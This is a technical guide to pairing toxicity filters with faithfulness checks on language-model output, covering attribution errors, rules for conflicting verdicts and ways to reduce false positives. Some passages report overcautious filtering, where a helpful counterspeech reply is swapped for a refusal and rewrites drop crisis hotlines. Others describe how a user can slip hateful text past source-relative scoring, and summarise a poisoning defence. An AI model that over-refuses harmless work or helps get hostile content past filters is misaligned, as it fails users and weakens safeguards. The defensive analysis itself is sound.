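A reader who learns that two members walked out during the minister's speech will probably infer that they objected to it, but a strict faithfulness checker may mark "left in protest" as unsupported. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) found that two language models accepted fewer unstated inferences about social situations than people did, although people were stricter than the models with short factual sentences.

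A faithfulness check's verdict may not show how serious the problem is. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) points out that FactCC, an early entailment-based checker, gives a mild paraphrase and a complete fabrication the same verdict when it rejects both. HaluGate's separate labels for neutral and contradiction help a little, but "left in protest" and an invented resignation could both be labeled neutral.

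Stricter rules can make a faithfulness check reject more consistent summaries. In one experiment in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), the share of consistent summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 54.9% when a judge's checklist gained three questions, about outdated information, misleading omissions, and jokes or reported speech presented as fact. Other versions of the checklist explicitly allowed plausible interpretations and loose but compatible wording, because human annotators had accepted them.

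#### Missing omissions and softened claims

A summary that reported the insult but left out the walkout and the refusal to apologise would get a perfect faithfulness score, because the article supports everything it says. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that refuses every question and so achieves 100% faithfulness.

Finding omissions requires a comparison in the other direction, from the source to the output. Nagar and colleagues do this in a separate step, in which their system selects key sentences from the source, measures how similar each is to the key phrases in the summary, and treats a sentence as missing if its highest similarity score is below a threshold.

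An entailment check would also normally miss a softened claim, because the weaker statement follows from the stronger one. Zahraei and colleagues count a summary as unfaithful if it says that a study "claims" a result when the source says the study confirmed it.

#### Working less well outside English

*Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on answers that language models wrote from Wikipedia articles. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on faithful answers and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing would score 50%.

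| Checker | English | French | German | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 79.1% | 66.1% | 71.5% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained by Alfano's team | 78.4% | 74.3% | 70.6% | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.6% | 75.6% | 76.1% | 76.7% | 81.0% |

The answers differed between languages, so some sets may have been harder. But all three checkers judged the same French answers, and MiniCheck, which was trained only on English, scored about 9 points below Qwen on them after nearly matching it in English. Training in the target language isn't always the best fix, since the Gemma checker in the table was trained only on English examples, and English training gave the best average results across languages.

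### Who said it?

The article about the minister supports "The minister called them vermin" but not "They are vermin", because reporting that someone said something doesn't establish that it is true. Both sentences contain the same insult, so a toxicity filter that confuses reporting an insult with making one may flag both. An entailment model should label the attributed sentence as entailment and the unattributed one as neutral.

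Language models do drop attributions. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the proposed US ban on TikTok and asked questions a reporter might ask. Twelve of the 40 responses contained unsupported statements. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they added their own interpretations or presented someone's opinion as fact, as when a senator's view from a hearing became an undisputed statement about TikTok's dangers. The researchers' initial list of error types had no category for this, so they filed most such cases under "miscellaneous".

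#### Accepting the bare statement

Some evidence suggests that checkers would miss these errors. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Ross and Pavlick, with 1,500 sentence pairs and 137 verbs, in which both people and BERT tended to treat what follows verbs such as "say" as true. AlignScore and HaluGate's entailment model are closely related to BERT, so they may share this tendency. If human raters have it too, models will learn it from some of the training labels.

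*Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2023) tested whether language models recognise that "These persons were allegedly inhabiting the home" doesn't establish that they were. On 900 sentence pairs with words such as "allegedly" and "reportedly", one version of GPT-4 was right 70% of the time, and the other models, including a newer GPT-4, were right between 5% and 38% of the time. People found such questions easy. Those models are now very old, but De Santis and colleagues reported only about 65% accuracy when they asked more recent models whether a statement inside another, like the one after "Jordan heard", was asserted as fact.

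#### Rejecting the accurate report

A badly instructed judge makes the opposite mistake. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, studied teams of three AI agents planning a trip, in which the booking agent was told to name the wrong city. When the agents could read each other's messages, the measured rate of false statements rose from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues first thought this meant the error had spread.

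The judge had instructions to count any statement incompatible with the facts, so it counted sentences such as "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona", which correctly report a colleague's mistake. Rodrigues then had three other language models label each wrong value as asserted or attributed to someone else. Of 50 messages from the other two agents, 49 attributed the wrong city to another source and one gave the correct city. None asserted the wrong city, so the apparent increase in false statements disappeared.

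This test compared messages with known facts, not with a source document, and no person has yet checked the labels. Later runs with other judges and prompts mostly gave similar results, though a few found a small increase in asserted errors. Even so, the three judges agreed well on which errors were asserted (kappa 0.76), so current language models may be able to make this distinction if the prompt asks for it. NVIDIA's example prompt doesn't mention attribution.

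#### Losing the speaker when splitting claims

The splitting step can introduce an attribution error before the entailment model runs. Suppose the output is "The minister said that asylum seekers are vermin and left the chamber", and the splitter returns "Asylum seekers are vermin" and "The minister left the chamber". The check will then correctly reject the first claim, but the output only attributed that claim to the minister.

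Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, describe a splitter with automatic checks that each claim makes a single statement, that every name and number is kept in at least one claim, and that no two claims repeat each other. The faulty split would pass all three checks because the minister still appears in the second claim, so the splitting model's instructions have to prevent the loss. Another safeguard, which *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026) uses for customer conversations, is to attach the speaker's name to every claim and label the claim as a fact, an intention or a condition.

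None of these studies measured how often AlignScore, MiniCheck or HaluGate accepts "They are vermin" when the source only quotes someone saying so. A developer can test this by taking quotations from the application's own sources and writing two claims for each, one that attributes the words to the speaker and one that states them as fact. A checker that accepts both claims isn't checking attribution, even if it scores well on the twelve tasks above.

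## What happens when the toxicity filter and the faithfulness check disagree?

An accurate summary of a hate-crime trial may have to report what the defendant shouted, so it can pass the faithfulness check and fail the toxicity filter. A polite summary that invents an apology can do the opposite. A developer who runs both checks has to decide what the system should do for each of the four combinations of pass and fail.

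| | Toxicity filter passes the answer | Toxicity filter flags the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness check passes it | Show the answer. | Find out whether the answer attributes the abuse to a speaker, then follow the operator's policy on quotations. |
| Faithfulness check rejects it | Correct or withhold the unsupported claim. | Block the answer. |

The hard case is a faithful answer that the toxicity filter flags. Many such answers are harmless. An answer about a hate-crime trial may need to quote the defendant's words because they may be the main evidence of the motive. If a user asks what a housing report says about Roma tenants, the right answer may be that landlords called them dirty. The filter can also flag an answer that contains no insult, just because the source is about gay people.

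A faithful answer can also be abusive. If a user uploads a racist pamphlet and asks for a summary, the model might restate the pamphlet's claims as facts. The pamphlet supports those claims, so the summary should pass the faithfulness check.

### Four ways to combine the verdicts

A developer could use any of these rules:

1. Block the answer if either check fails.
2. Block the answer only if both checks fail.
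3. Send the answer to a second judge if the checks disagree.
4. Score the source for toxicity as well, and flag only toxicity that the output adds. Unsupported claims still fail.

Suppose a news report says, "A man shouted 'Migrants are filth' at a shopkeeper and threw a bottle. On Monday, a jury convicted him of a hate crime." The next table applies the rules to five sentences a model might write about this report. The scores are invented. Both checks use a threshold of 0.5, and the source sentence with the insult scores 0.90 for toxicity.

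| Output | Toxicity | Support | Either fails | Both fail | Second judge | Source scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A jury convicted the man on Monday." | 0.02 | 0.97 | Show | Show | Show | Show |
| "The man shouted that migrants are filth." | 0.88 | 0.95 | Block | Show | Judge | Show |
| "The man apologised to the shopkeeper." | 0.01 | 0.04 | Block | Show | Judge | Block |
| "The shopkeeper is a filthy liar." | 0.97 | 0.02 | Block | Block | Block | Block |
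| "Migrants are filth." | 0.94 | 0.70 | Block | Show | Judge | Show |

"Migrants are filth" is unfaithful as a bare statement because the report only quotes the man as saying it. The faithfulness checker's support score of 0.70 is a mistake of the kind described in the previous section.

If the operator allows quotations, a good system would show the conviction and the attributed insult and block the other three sentences. If the system blocks a sentence when either check fails, its only mistake is blocking the attributed insult. If it blocks only when both fail, it wrongly shows the invented apology and the bare insult. Scoring the source as well lets the attributed insult through, but also the bare insult, because the source contains the same words and the faithfulness check wrongly passed it. With a second judge, three of the five decisions depend on that judge's accuracy.

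### Why requiring both checks to fail is unsafe

Blocking an answer only if it fails both checks stops few good answers. If the toxicity filter wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, the faithfulness check wrongly rejects 5% of faithful ones, and the errors are independent, this rule blocks only 0.15% of answers that are both harmless and faithful (0.03 × 0.05).

Blocking an answer only when both checks flag it stops few bad answers. Suppose each check catches 80% of the problems it targets, the toxicity filter wrongly flags 3% of non-toxic answers, and the faithfulness check wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones. The system then blocks about 2.4% of polite but unfaithful answers (0.80 × 0.03) and about 4% of abusive but faithful ones (0.80 × 0.05). It blocks only 64% of answers that are both abusive and unfaithful (0.80 × 0.80), which is less than either check would catch alone.

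Under this rule, adding a faithfulness check to a working toxicity filter makes the filter much worse, because users now see almost all the abusive but faithful output that it used to block.

### What it costs to block if either check fails

Let f_t be the share of harmless, faithful answers that the toxicity filter flags, and f_u the share that the faithfulness check rejects. Adding them counts some answers twice, so the share that the system stops is

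stopped = f_t + f_u − (share that fails both checks)

In this example, the toxicity filter wrongly flags 3% of harmless, faithful answers, and the faithfulness check wrongly rejects 5%. If these errors are independent, they overlap on 0.15% of answers, and the system stops 7.85% in total (1 − 0.97 × 0.95). The total is 8% if the errors never coincide, and 5% if the faithfulness check rejects every answer that the toxicity filter flags. This table gives the numbers for 10,000 harmless, faithful answers.

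| How the errors overlap | Only toxicity filter fails | Only faithfulness check fails | Both fail | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 300 | 500 | 0 | 800 |
| Independently | 285 | 485 | 15 | 785 |
| As much as possible | 0 | 200 | 300 | 500 |

The two checks could plausibly make mistakes on the same answers more or less often than if their errors were independent. Long answers give both checks more chances to make a mistake. A sentence that quotes abuse can also cause both errors, if the insult raises the toxicity score and the claim splitter omits who said it. But a word-for-word quotation should be easy for a faithfulness check, since the source contains the same words, while it is especially hard for a toxicity filter.

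The share of good answers that the system stops depends more on their subject than on how much the two checks' errors overlap. Perspective wrongly flagged about 20% of experts' replies to hate speech. If a toxicity filter wrongly flagged 20% of news summaries that quote abuse, and the faithfulness check still wrongly flagged 5%, the system would stop 24% of the good summaries if the errors were independent, and between 20% and 25% however they overlapped. A developer who knew only the 7.85% average would badly underestimate how many of these summaries are stopped.

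To measure the overlap, a developer has to run both checks on every answer in a labeled sample and store both verdicts. Ordinary logs may not be enough, because some systems stop at the first failure. Databricks, for example, runs its blocking guardrails in parallel and blocks the request as soon as one triggers.

Blocking an answer that fails either check is still reasonable when both kinds of error are serious and withholding an answer does little harm. This rule might suit a homework helper for young children, but it would not suit a tool that summarises court cases.

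### What a second judge should decide

When the two checks disagree, a person or a language model can act as a second judge. If the checks' errors are independent, they disagree on 770 of the 10,000 harmless, faithful answers, and another 15 fail both. If the judge wrongly blocks a tenth of the 770, the system blocks 92 answers (77 plus the 15), or 0.92%, instead of the 785 it would block if failing either check were enough.

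However, the judge can also approve inventions that the faithfulness check had caught. Suppose the chatbot gives another 500 answers with polite inventions, and the faithfulness check catches 400 of them. The toxicity filter would pass about 388 of those 400, so they would go to the judge. If it wrongly approves a tenth, users would see about 39 answers with inventions that the faithfulness check alone would have stopped.

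A safer version sends an answer to the judge only if it is faithful but flagged, and treats every unsupported claim as a failure. With the same judge, this would block about 5.3% of harmless, faithful answers, nearly all because of errors in the faithfulness check. It also gives the judge one clear task.

The judge needs the source, the answer and the flagged sentence so that it can do more than repeat the toxicity test. It should decide whether the answer attributes the abuse to the right speaker and whether the operator allows such words in a quotation. The language model that ran the faithfulness check is a poor choice of judge because it may repeat any mistake it made about who said what.

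If the judge is a person, the user has to wait. NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* describes a customer-service assistant that withholds an answer with a trust score below 0.7 and tells the user it will connect them with another agent. The sample code only sends this message and stops, so the developer has to build the handover. Escalation can also waste people's time. In one example, the assistant appropriately declined to give out a phone number, but its reply scored 0.45 and failed the check.

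### Scoring the source as well

A filter that scores the source can separate abuse that the model added from abuse that it reported. This is source-relative toxicity. For each output sentence *i*, let o_i be its toxicity score and p_i the score of the source sentence that best supports it. The filter counts the output sentence as adding toxicity if

o_i ≥ t and log-odds(o_i) − log-odds(p_i) ≥ d

Here *t* is the usual threshold and *d* is the smallest increase in log-odds that matters, for example 1. In the news report about the bottle, the attributed insult scores 0.88 and its source sentence 0.90. Their log-odds are 2.0 and 2.2, so the output adds no toxicity by this measure. If a model rewrote a source sentence scoring 0.05 as one scoring 0.97, the log-odds would rise by 6.4 and the filter would flag it.

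The minimum increase is useful for scores close to the threshold. A source sentence at 0.49 and an output sentence at 0.51 fall on opposite sides of 0.5, but their log-odds differ by only 0.08.

The comparison also cancels some of the classifier's errors. If the word "gay" raises the score of an accurate summary, it probably raises the score of the source sentence too. If this removes two thirds of the toxicity filter's false positives, its false positive rate falls from 3% to 1%, and the two checks together stop 5.95% of harmless, faithful answers instead of 7.85%.

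#### Where the comparison fails

A summary that only repeats an insult from its source can still score as more toxic than the source. Neutral words around an insult lower the score, as Henderson and colleagues found with court opinions, and summaries leave many of those words out. Comparing a short output sentence with a long source passage can therefore make it look as if the model added toxicity. Comparing the output sentence with a single source sentence reduces this problem.

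Comparing the output with the most toxic sentence anywhere in the source causes the opposite error. A single quoted insult in a long article would let any insult in the summary pass the filter, including one about somebody else. The faithfulness check might still catch the invented insult, but the toxicity filter would not.

The most serious weakness of source-relative scoring is that a hostile user can supply the source. A user who pastes in a hateful text and asks for a summary can get the same hateful content past the filter. An operator should therefore use source-relative scoring only with sources it trusts, such as its own news archive, and should still require the answer to name the speaker.

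#### What researchers have compared so far

*Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) is an early study that scored the toxicity of both the retrieved passages and the model's output. It tested RETRO, a language model that looks up related passages as it writes. When RETRO retrieved from its own training data, its output was more toxic than that of a comparable GPT model without retrieval, especially after toxic prompts. The retrieved passages had a mean toxicity of 0.177, compared with 0.146 for the output. With Wikipedia as the database, the probability of toxic output was 35%, slightly below GPT's 37%.

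These results suggest that abusive sources can make the output more toxic and that cleaner ones can make it less so. But the researchers compared averages, which can't show whether a particular output repeated its source's abuse or added its own. They also didn't use the comparison to block any outputs.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, come closer to measuring toxicity relative to the source, because they look for toxic content that appears in a summary but not in the source document. However, their formula for flagging toxicity uses only the summary, so by itself it can't distinguish an accurately quoted insult from an added one.

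Their sentiment check does compare the document with the summary. It classifies the sentiment of both and flags the pair only if one is positive and the other negative. A developer could compare toxicity the same way, though Thota and Nilizadeh did not test this.

### Systems that pair the two checks

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs a toxicity filter and a faithfulness check on the same live answers and reports how often they disagree. Existing systems combine the checks for different purposes. NVIDIA and AWS screen live output, and *DeepPavlov Strikes Back* (Nikolaev, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) offers separate tools for screening it. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) only measures summaries, while Thota and Nilizadeh screen training data.

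| System | Toxicity check | Faithfulness check | Purpose | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails tutorial | Llama Guard | AlignScore | Screens live output | Either fails |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Content filters | Contextual grounding check | Screens live output | Either fails |
| LLM Guard | unbiased-toxic-roberta | DeBERTa entailment model | Screens live output | Left to the developer |
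| DeepPavlov 1.1 | Multilingual BERT | mmBERT | Offers tools for live output | None given |
| Summarisation study | toxic-bert and a RoBERTa classifier | GPT-5-mini as judge | Measures summaries | None |
| Poisoning defence | Llama Guard 4 | AlignScore | Screens training data | Any check fails |

#### Live filters

NVIDIA's tutorial builds a chatbot that answers from a company's documents. AlignScore first checks each answer against the retrieved passages, and then Llama Guard checks it against a safety policy. According to NVIDIA's *AlignScore Integration*, AlignScore uses the toolkit's standard fact-checking procedure, which stops as soon as an answer fails. Llama Guard therefore probably never checks an answer that AlignScore rejected.

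NVIDIA gives no accuracy figures for the pair and shows replies to only two questions, one about how to use an NVIDIA product and one about whether the product can help plan a theft. AlignScore runs only when the developer has switched on fact-checking for that type of question. The example code does this for questions about a report, so AlignScore may not have run on either test question.

A single Amazon Bedrock guardrail can contain both checks. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service replaces a response that violates the configured policies with a prepared message, or masks sensitive information in it. AWS also updates the underlying models automatically, so the checks' false positive rates, and how often they wrongly flag the same response, can change even if the developer changes nothing.

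LLM Guard, the archived toolkit, runs each check in a separate scanner that returns its own verdict. Protect AI's *Factual Consistency Scanner* compares the output with the prompt, so it can check a summary only if the prompt contains the source. It takes about 89 milliseconds per text on an ordinary server with ONNX, compared with 49 for the toxicity scanner. Running both in turn would take roughly 140 milliseconds, though the two were timed on texts of different lengths.

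Running the two checks in parallel can save time, but it limits the choice of rule for handling disagreements. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* recommends parallel checks when they are independent and share no state, and warns that the time saved may disappear if both compete for the same processor. Blocking the output when either check fails suits this design, but source-relative toxicity and a second judge both need a further step to combine the results.

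DeepPavlov 1.1 is an open-source toolkit with a toxicity classifier and a faithfulness detector that could serve as the two checks. The classifier takes 1.4 milliseconds per text and the detector takes 8.8 when a powerful graphics processor handles many texts at once. Nikolaev and colleagues tested the tools on separate datasets, so their results don't show how the verdicts combine.

| DeepPavlov tool | Measure | English | Average over all tested languages |
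|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | F1 | 97.0 | 81.6 (15 languages) |
| Faithfulness detector | Overlap with the correct unsupported text | 70.7 | 62.3 (14 languages) |

The faithfulness detector marks the unsupported words in an answer, so a developer could remove a false detail without blocking the rest. But Nikolaev and colleagues say it performs poorly on summaries and isn't ready for high-stakes use. They also report inconsistent labels in the toxicity training data. The toxicity classifier's training settings limit each text to 64 tokens, a few dozen words, so developers should score long answers in short pieces.

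#### Studies that don't screen live output

Braun and colleagues tested steering vectors, which change a language model's internal numbers to push its writing towards, for example, simpler or more toxic language. They scored the model's summaries with toxic-bert but did not block any.

Braun and colleagues list eight labels for toxic-bert, including identity_attack, sexual_explicit and non_toxic. Hanu's *Detoxify* lists six, with identity_hate instead of identity_attack and without sexual_explicit or non_toxic. The error probably didn't affect the results, because Braun and colleagues used only the toxic and severe_toxic scores, and toxic-bert has both labels.

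News summaries written by a small Llama model without steering had an average toxic-bert score of 0.00. The average was therefore below 0.005, so at most 1% of the summaries could have scored 0.5 or more. This suggests that a filter set at 0.5 would rarely flag ordinary news summaries, but it also means the study had hardly any faithful summaries with abusive quotations.

Strong steering towards toxicity raised the average toxicity score to 0.27, and the text often collapsed into repeated toxic words. GPT-5-mini's average faithfulness rating for 250 summaries fell from 0.93 without steering to 0.69 with strong steering, but those summaries seem to have been steered towards simpler language. The ratings therefore don't show how toxicity and faithfulness are related in the same summaries.

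Thota and Nilizadeh defend against an attacker who slips altered summaries into the data used to fine-tune a summarisation model. Their system first picks the 20% of training examples with the most influence on the model. It then checks these for reversed sentiment, toxicity, factual errors and bias against a group, and flags any example that fails at least one check.

The attackers' toxic summaries were of ordinary news articles, encyclopedia entries and scientific papers, so the model had mostly added the abuse rather than accurately quoting it. This makes the task easier than judging a summary of a hate-crime trial. When a tenth of the examples were poisoned, 91% to 96% of those flagged in the toxicity tests were poisoned, depending on the model. For factual errors, the range was 88% to 92%.

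The reported recall for toxic examples, 89% to 94%, apparently counts only those that reached the final checks. For BART-Large, one of the nine models, 83% of the toxic examples were among the most influential 20%, and the checks caught 94% of those, for an overall recall of about 78%.

Flagging an example if any check fails makes more sense for training data than for live answers. A false alarm in training makes the model unlearn a good example, while one in a live filter keeps an answer from a user. The measured loss in summary quality from training this way was tiny.

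### When an operator won't repeat a slur

Some operators don't want their product to print slurs, even in an accurate quotation. Braun and colleagues similarly write that summaries "must not reproduce hateful, harassing, or threatening language". One good reason for such a policy is that a slur can hurt a reader from the targeted group even with a speaker's name attached, and a screenshot may leave the name out. Another is that most readers can understand a trial report without the exact word.

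But softening a quotation can make the summary misleading or false. These sentences are possible summaries of the report about the shopkeeper.

| Output | Repeats the insult? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| "The man shouted that migrants are filth." | Yes | Yes |
| "The man shouted a dehumanising insult about migrants." | No | Yes |
| "The man made an offensive remark." | No | Yes, but it hides the target |
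| "The man and the shopkeeper had an argument." | No | No |

The operator can usually meet both requirements by describing the insult and its target, as the second sentence does. An entailment check normally accepts softened claims like the third sentence, and a toxicity filter is unlikely to flag it. A system that retries until an answer passes both checks may therefore replace a clear report of a hate crime with a vague one.

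A written policy can allow discussion of hate without allowing slurs. For example, the Llama Guard policy in NVIDIA's tutorial forbids slurs and insults based on characteristics such as race or religion, but permits discussion of hate and of violent historical events. It doesn't specify whether quoting a slur counts as using it, so an operator who adopts it should add a sentence about quotations.

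Some users, such as lawyers preparing a case or journalists checking a quotation, need the exact words. If the operator still won't print them, the answer can mark the omission with dashes and link to the source, so that readers don't mistake the softened version for the original.

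## How can false positives be reduced without dropping the filter?

A wrong flag does most of its harm when the system blocks the answer. The easiest fixes are therefore to change where the filter runs or what the system does after a flag, without changing the classifier.

### Filtering answers instead of prompts

Some chatbots filter the user's prompt, some the model's answer, and some both. Hu, Park and colleagues compared these setups in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026).

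Their main test used 1,250 conversations, each with one prompt and one answer. Annotators wrote prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them. People then rated every prompt and answer on a four-level scale, and the researchers counted the top two levels as harmful. The filter was Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, so the results apply to toxic-bert only indirectly.

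Hu and colleagues judged each setup by two outcomes:

- Usefulness is the share of all conversations in which the user sees a harmless, relevant answer.
- Harmful Exposure is the share of all conversations in which the user sees a harmful answer.

A blocked conversation adds to neither.

| Setup | Usefulness | Harmful Exposure | Conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0.00% |
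| Filter on prompts | 47.84% | 1.28% | 49.76% |
| Filter on answers | 85.68% | 2.40% | 9.60% |
| Filter on both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 52.08% |
| Filter on answers, with rewriting | 95.04% | 2.40% | 0.24% |

Filtering prompts blocked half the conversations because about half the prompts were harmful by design. But only 37 of the 618 harmful prompts led the language models to give a harmful answer, so a filter on answers can let the safe replies through.

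Filtering only answers would have let users see 30 harmful answers, compared with 16 when filtering only prompts and 12 when filtering both. Hu and colleagues suggest that a developer first decide how much exposure to harmful answers is acceptable, then pick the most useful setup within that limit. In this test, a limit of 2% would rule out filtering only answers, despite its much higher Usefulness.

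The counts also show that the filter was inaccurate. It caught only 16 of the 46 harmful answers. It flagged 120 answers in total, so its precision was 13%. The other 104 flagged answers were among the 1,204 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 8.6%. Hu and colleagues report a false positive rate of 2.08% because they count only blocks that follow a harmless prompt and divide by all 1,250 conversations.

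A second test used 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat. GPT-5 wrote new answers, a small classifier trained on ToxicChat served as the filter, and language models rather than people judged the results.

| Setup | Usefulness | Harmful Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 95.79% | 1.33% |
| Filter on prompts | 84.31% | 0.28% |
| Filter on answers | 92.55% | 0.62% |
| Filter on both | 83.20% | 0.19% |
| Filter on answers, with rewriting | 95.99% | 0.62% |

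The order is the same, although the gaps are smaller. The classifier had seen about half of these prompts in training, but leaving those out did not change the order.

Using the answer filter alone instead of both filters affects very few conversations on real traffic. Hu and colleagues replayed two days of production traffic, 150,454 inputs with automatic harm labels. The switch would have prevented about 38 blocks of harmless prompts and let through roughly two more harmful answers.

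A chatbot developer who filters both prompts and answers can try removing the prompt filter to reduce false positives. This is a bad idea for an agent that can send emails or delete files, because the answer filter may run after the agent has done harm.

### Rewriting flagged answers

The system can replace a flagged answer with a safer one instead of blocking it. In the setup Hu and colleagues chose, small classifiers first decide whether the flagged answer needs a rewrite or a refusal with an explanation. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, then writes the replacement, and the original filter checks it. If the filter flags the replacement too, the system blocks it and doesn't try again.

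Of the 120 flagged answers in the main test, 117 got a replacement that passed. Human reviewers labeled all 117 replacements safe and relevant, and Usefulness rose from 85.68% to 95.04%. Harmful Exposure stayed at 2.40% because the filter never flagged the 30 harmful answers, so they weren't rewritten.

However, much of this gain came from refusals. The system tried to rewrite only 37 of the 120 answers and sent the other 83 to be refused. At most 16 of those 83 were harmful, so at least 67 were harmless. Most of the harmless answers replied to harmful prompts, so a refusal was often acceptable. But a refusal counts as relevant in the Usefulness score if it addresses the prompt, so the score overstates how much of the original content users got back.

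In one example, a user claimed that Hindus are less successful because they are not intelligent. The model replied that this was a harmful stereotype with no scientific basis, and explained how education, discrimination and economic opportunity affect success. The filter flagged this reply, and the system replaced it with a short refusal that cited a policy against stereotypes. Both versions count as useful, which hides the fact that the original was clearly better. Toxicity classifiers make the same error with counterspeech, and here the replacement made the error more polite without correcting it.

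Real rewrites lose detail too. An answer about dating apps for people interested in BDSM became advice about "alternative lifestyles" and "personal growth" that named no apps, but the reviewers still labeled it relevant.

The most serious loss was in conversations related to self-harm, where some replacements left out crisis hotlines that the original answer had included. Hu and colleagues can't say how often this happened. A developer can guard against it by having the system add crisis information to the end of every rewrite on that subject, whatever the language model wrote.

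The way the researchers tuned the rewriting prompts may encourage vagueness. For ToxicChat, an automatic search improved the prompts by scoring their results. Passing the filter made up 60% of the score, relevance 30% and an independent check for harm 10%. This scoring rewards removing trigger words, even from harmless text.

Rewriting is fast if small classifiers choose between a rewrite and a refusal. Choosing and writing together took 0.47 seconds on average in the main test, compared with 13.8 seconds when a language model chose. The delay affects only flagged answers, though the filter has to check the whole replacement before the user sees any of it.

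All the conversations had a single turn, and the main test used handwritten English prompts, so the percentages won't carry over to ordinary use. The study also didn't test answers based on a document. If a summariser rewrites a flagged summary, the faithfulness check has to run again on the new version.

### Sending uncertain texts to a second judge

Another option is to use the classifier for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built this into CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing training data. The library scores each text with Detoxify and uses the highest label score. By default, it accepts texts that score below 0.1 and rejects those above 0.5. It can send anything in between to a language model. For clinical, legal or social science texts, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend raising the lower threshold to 0.2, so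 that fewer harmless discussions of sensitive subjects go to the language model.

CuratorKIT screens training data, where wrongly rejecting a text does little harm. It rejects texts that score above 0.5 and has a language model judge those between 0.1 and 0.5. In a live filter, the same thresholds would not help most users affected by wrong flags. A simple filter with a threshold of 0.5 also rejects everything above 0.5 but passes the rest. The language model can catch more abuse between 0.1 and 0.5, but it may also reject harmless texts that the simple filter would pass. Compared with the simple filter, false positives can therefore only stay the same or rise. They would fall only compared with a much stricter filter that rejects everything above 0.1.

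#### Where the two thresholds should be

As with a single threshold, the choice depends on L_m, the loss from missing a toxic text, and L_f, the loss from blocking a harmless one. A second judge adds its own cost, L_j. If a text is toxic with probability *p* and the judge is always right, then

- showing the text costs L_m × p on average,
- blocking it costs L_f × (1 − p), and
- asking the judge costs L_j.

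Asking the judge is cheapest when

L_j / L_m < p < 1 − L_j / L_f

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) uses losses of this kind, with L_m = 5, L_f = 1 and L_j = 0.5. These values give a band from 0.1 to 0.5, which happens to match CuratorKIT's defaults. If a developer considers a wrong block ten times as bad (L_f = 10), the upper threshold rises to 0.95.

These formulas require true probabilities, which toxic-bert's scores are not. On 435 news comments, Yadav measured an AUC of 0.88 for toxic-bert but a calibration error of 0.24, so its scores were off by about 24 percentage points on average when read as probabilities. The formulas still show which way to move each threshold.

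#### False positives that score near 1

Even an upper threshold of 0.95 would leave some of the worst false positives in place. The *Loving v. Virginia* quotation, at 0.60, would reach the judge. But "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scored 0.997, so the system would still block it without sending it to the judge. Raising the threshold further doesn't solve this, because toxic-bert gives very different texts nearly identical scores close to 1.

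Evidence from social media suggests that false positives are common. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day and tested classifiers on them in eight languages. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were offensive but didn't attack a protected group. Others quoted hate without endorsing it.

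toxic-bert is supposed to flag many offensive tweets, so the 38% isn't an estimate of its error rate. But quotations near the top of the ranking would be errors for toxic-bert as well. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that such classifiers are better at choosing what people should review than at making the decision. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score.

A developer should therefore send every flagged answer to the judge, including those that score 0.99, and let low-scoring answers pass. This is affordable because flags are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 chatbot answers, the filter flagged 339, of which 40 were toxic. At the price of GPT-5.2 in the BELLS-O benchmark, judging all 339 would cost about 32 cents. If the judge misjudged 5% of the toxic answers and 5% of the harmless ones, wrong blocks would fall from 299 to about 15, and 2 of the 40 toxic answers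 would get through. Each flagged answer would take about a second longer.

#### Choosing the judge

The best current models are very good at classifying the short sentences that confuse toxicity classifiers. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested several models on HateCheck, where GPT-6 Sol had a macro-F1 of 0.976. Jev, a cheaper model that picks from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, scored 0.960 at about 3% of the cost.

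These scores probably overstate how well both models perform, because HateCheck has been public for years and its sentences come from templates. On real comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.68 and Jev 0.69, although some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent labels.

Giving the judge a written definition doesn't always help. Paschalides and colleagues gave models each dataset's definition of hate speech, which changed up to 28% of a model's answers. Agreement with the human labels improved significantly in 29% of the comparisons and got significantly worse in as many. Prompts that explain the difference between use and mention worked well for GPT-4, but a developer should test them on the model that will be the judge.

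Guard models can be poor at detecting rudeness. On Yadav's 435 comments, five open guard models had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.83, all lower than toxic-bert's. Developers train guard models to find clear policy violations, so a guard model may let through an insult that toxic-bert correctly flagged. This is a problem only if the operator wants to block insults as well as hate and threats.

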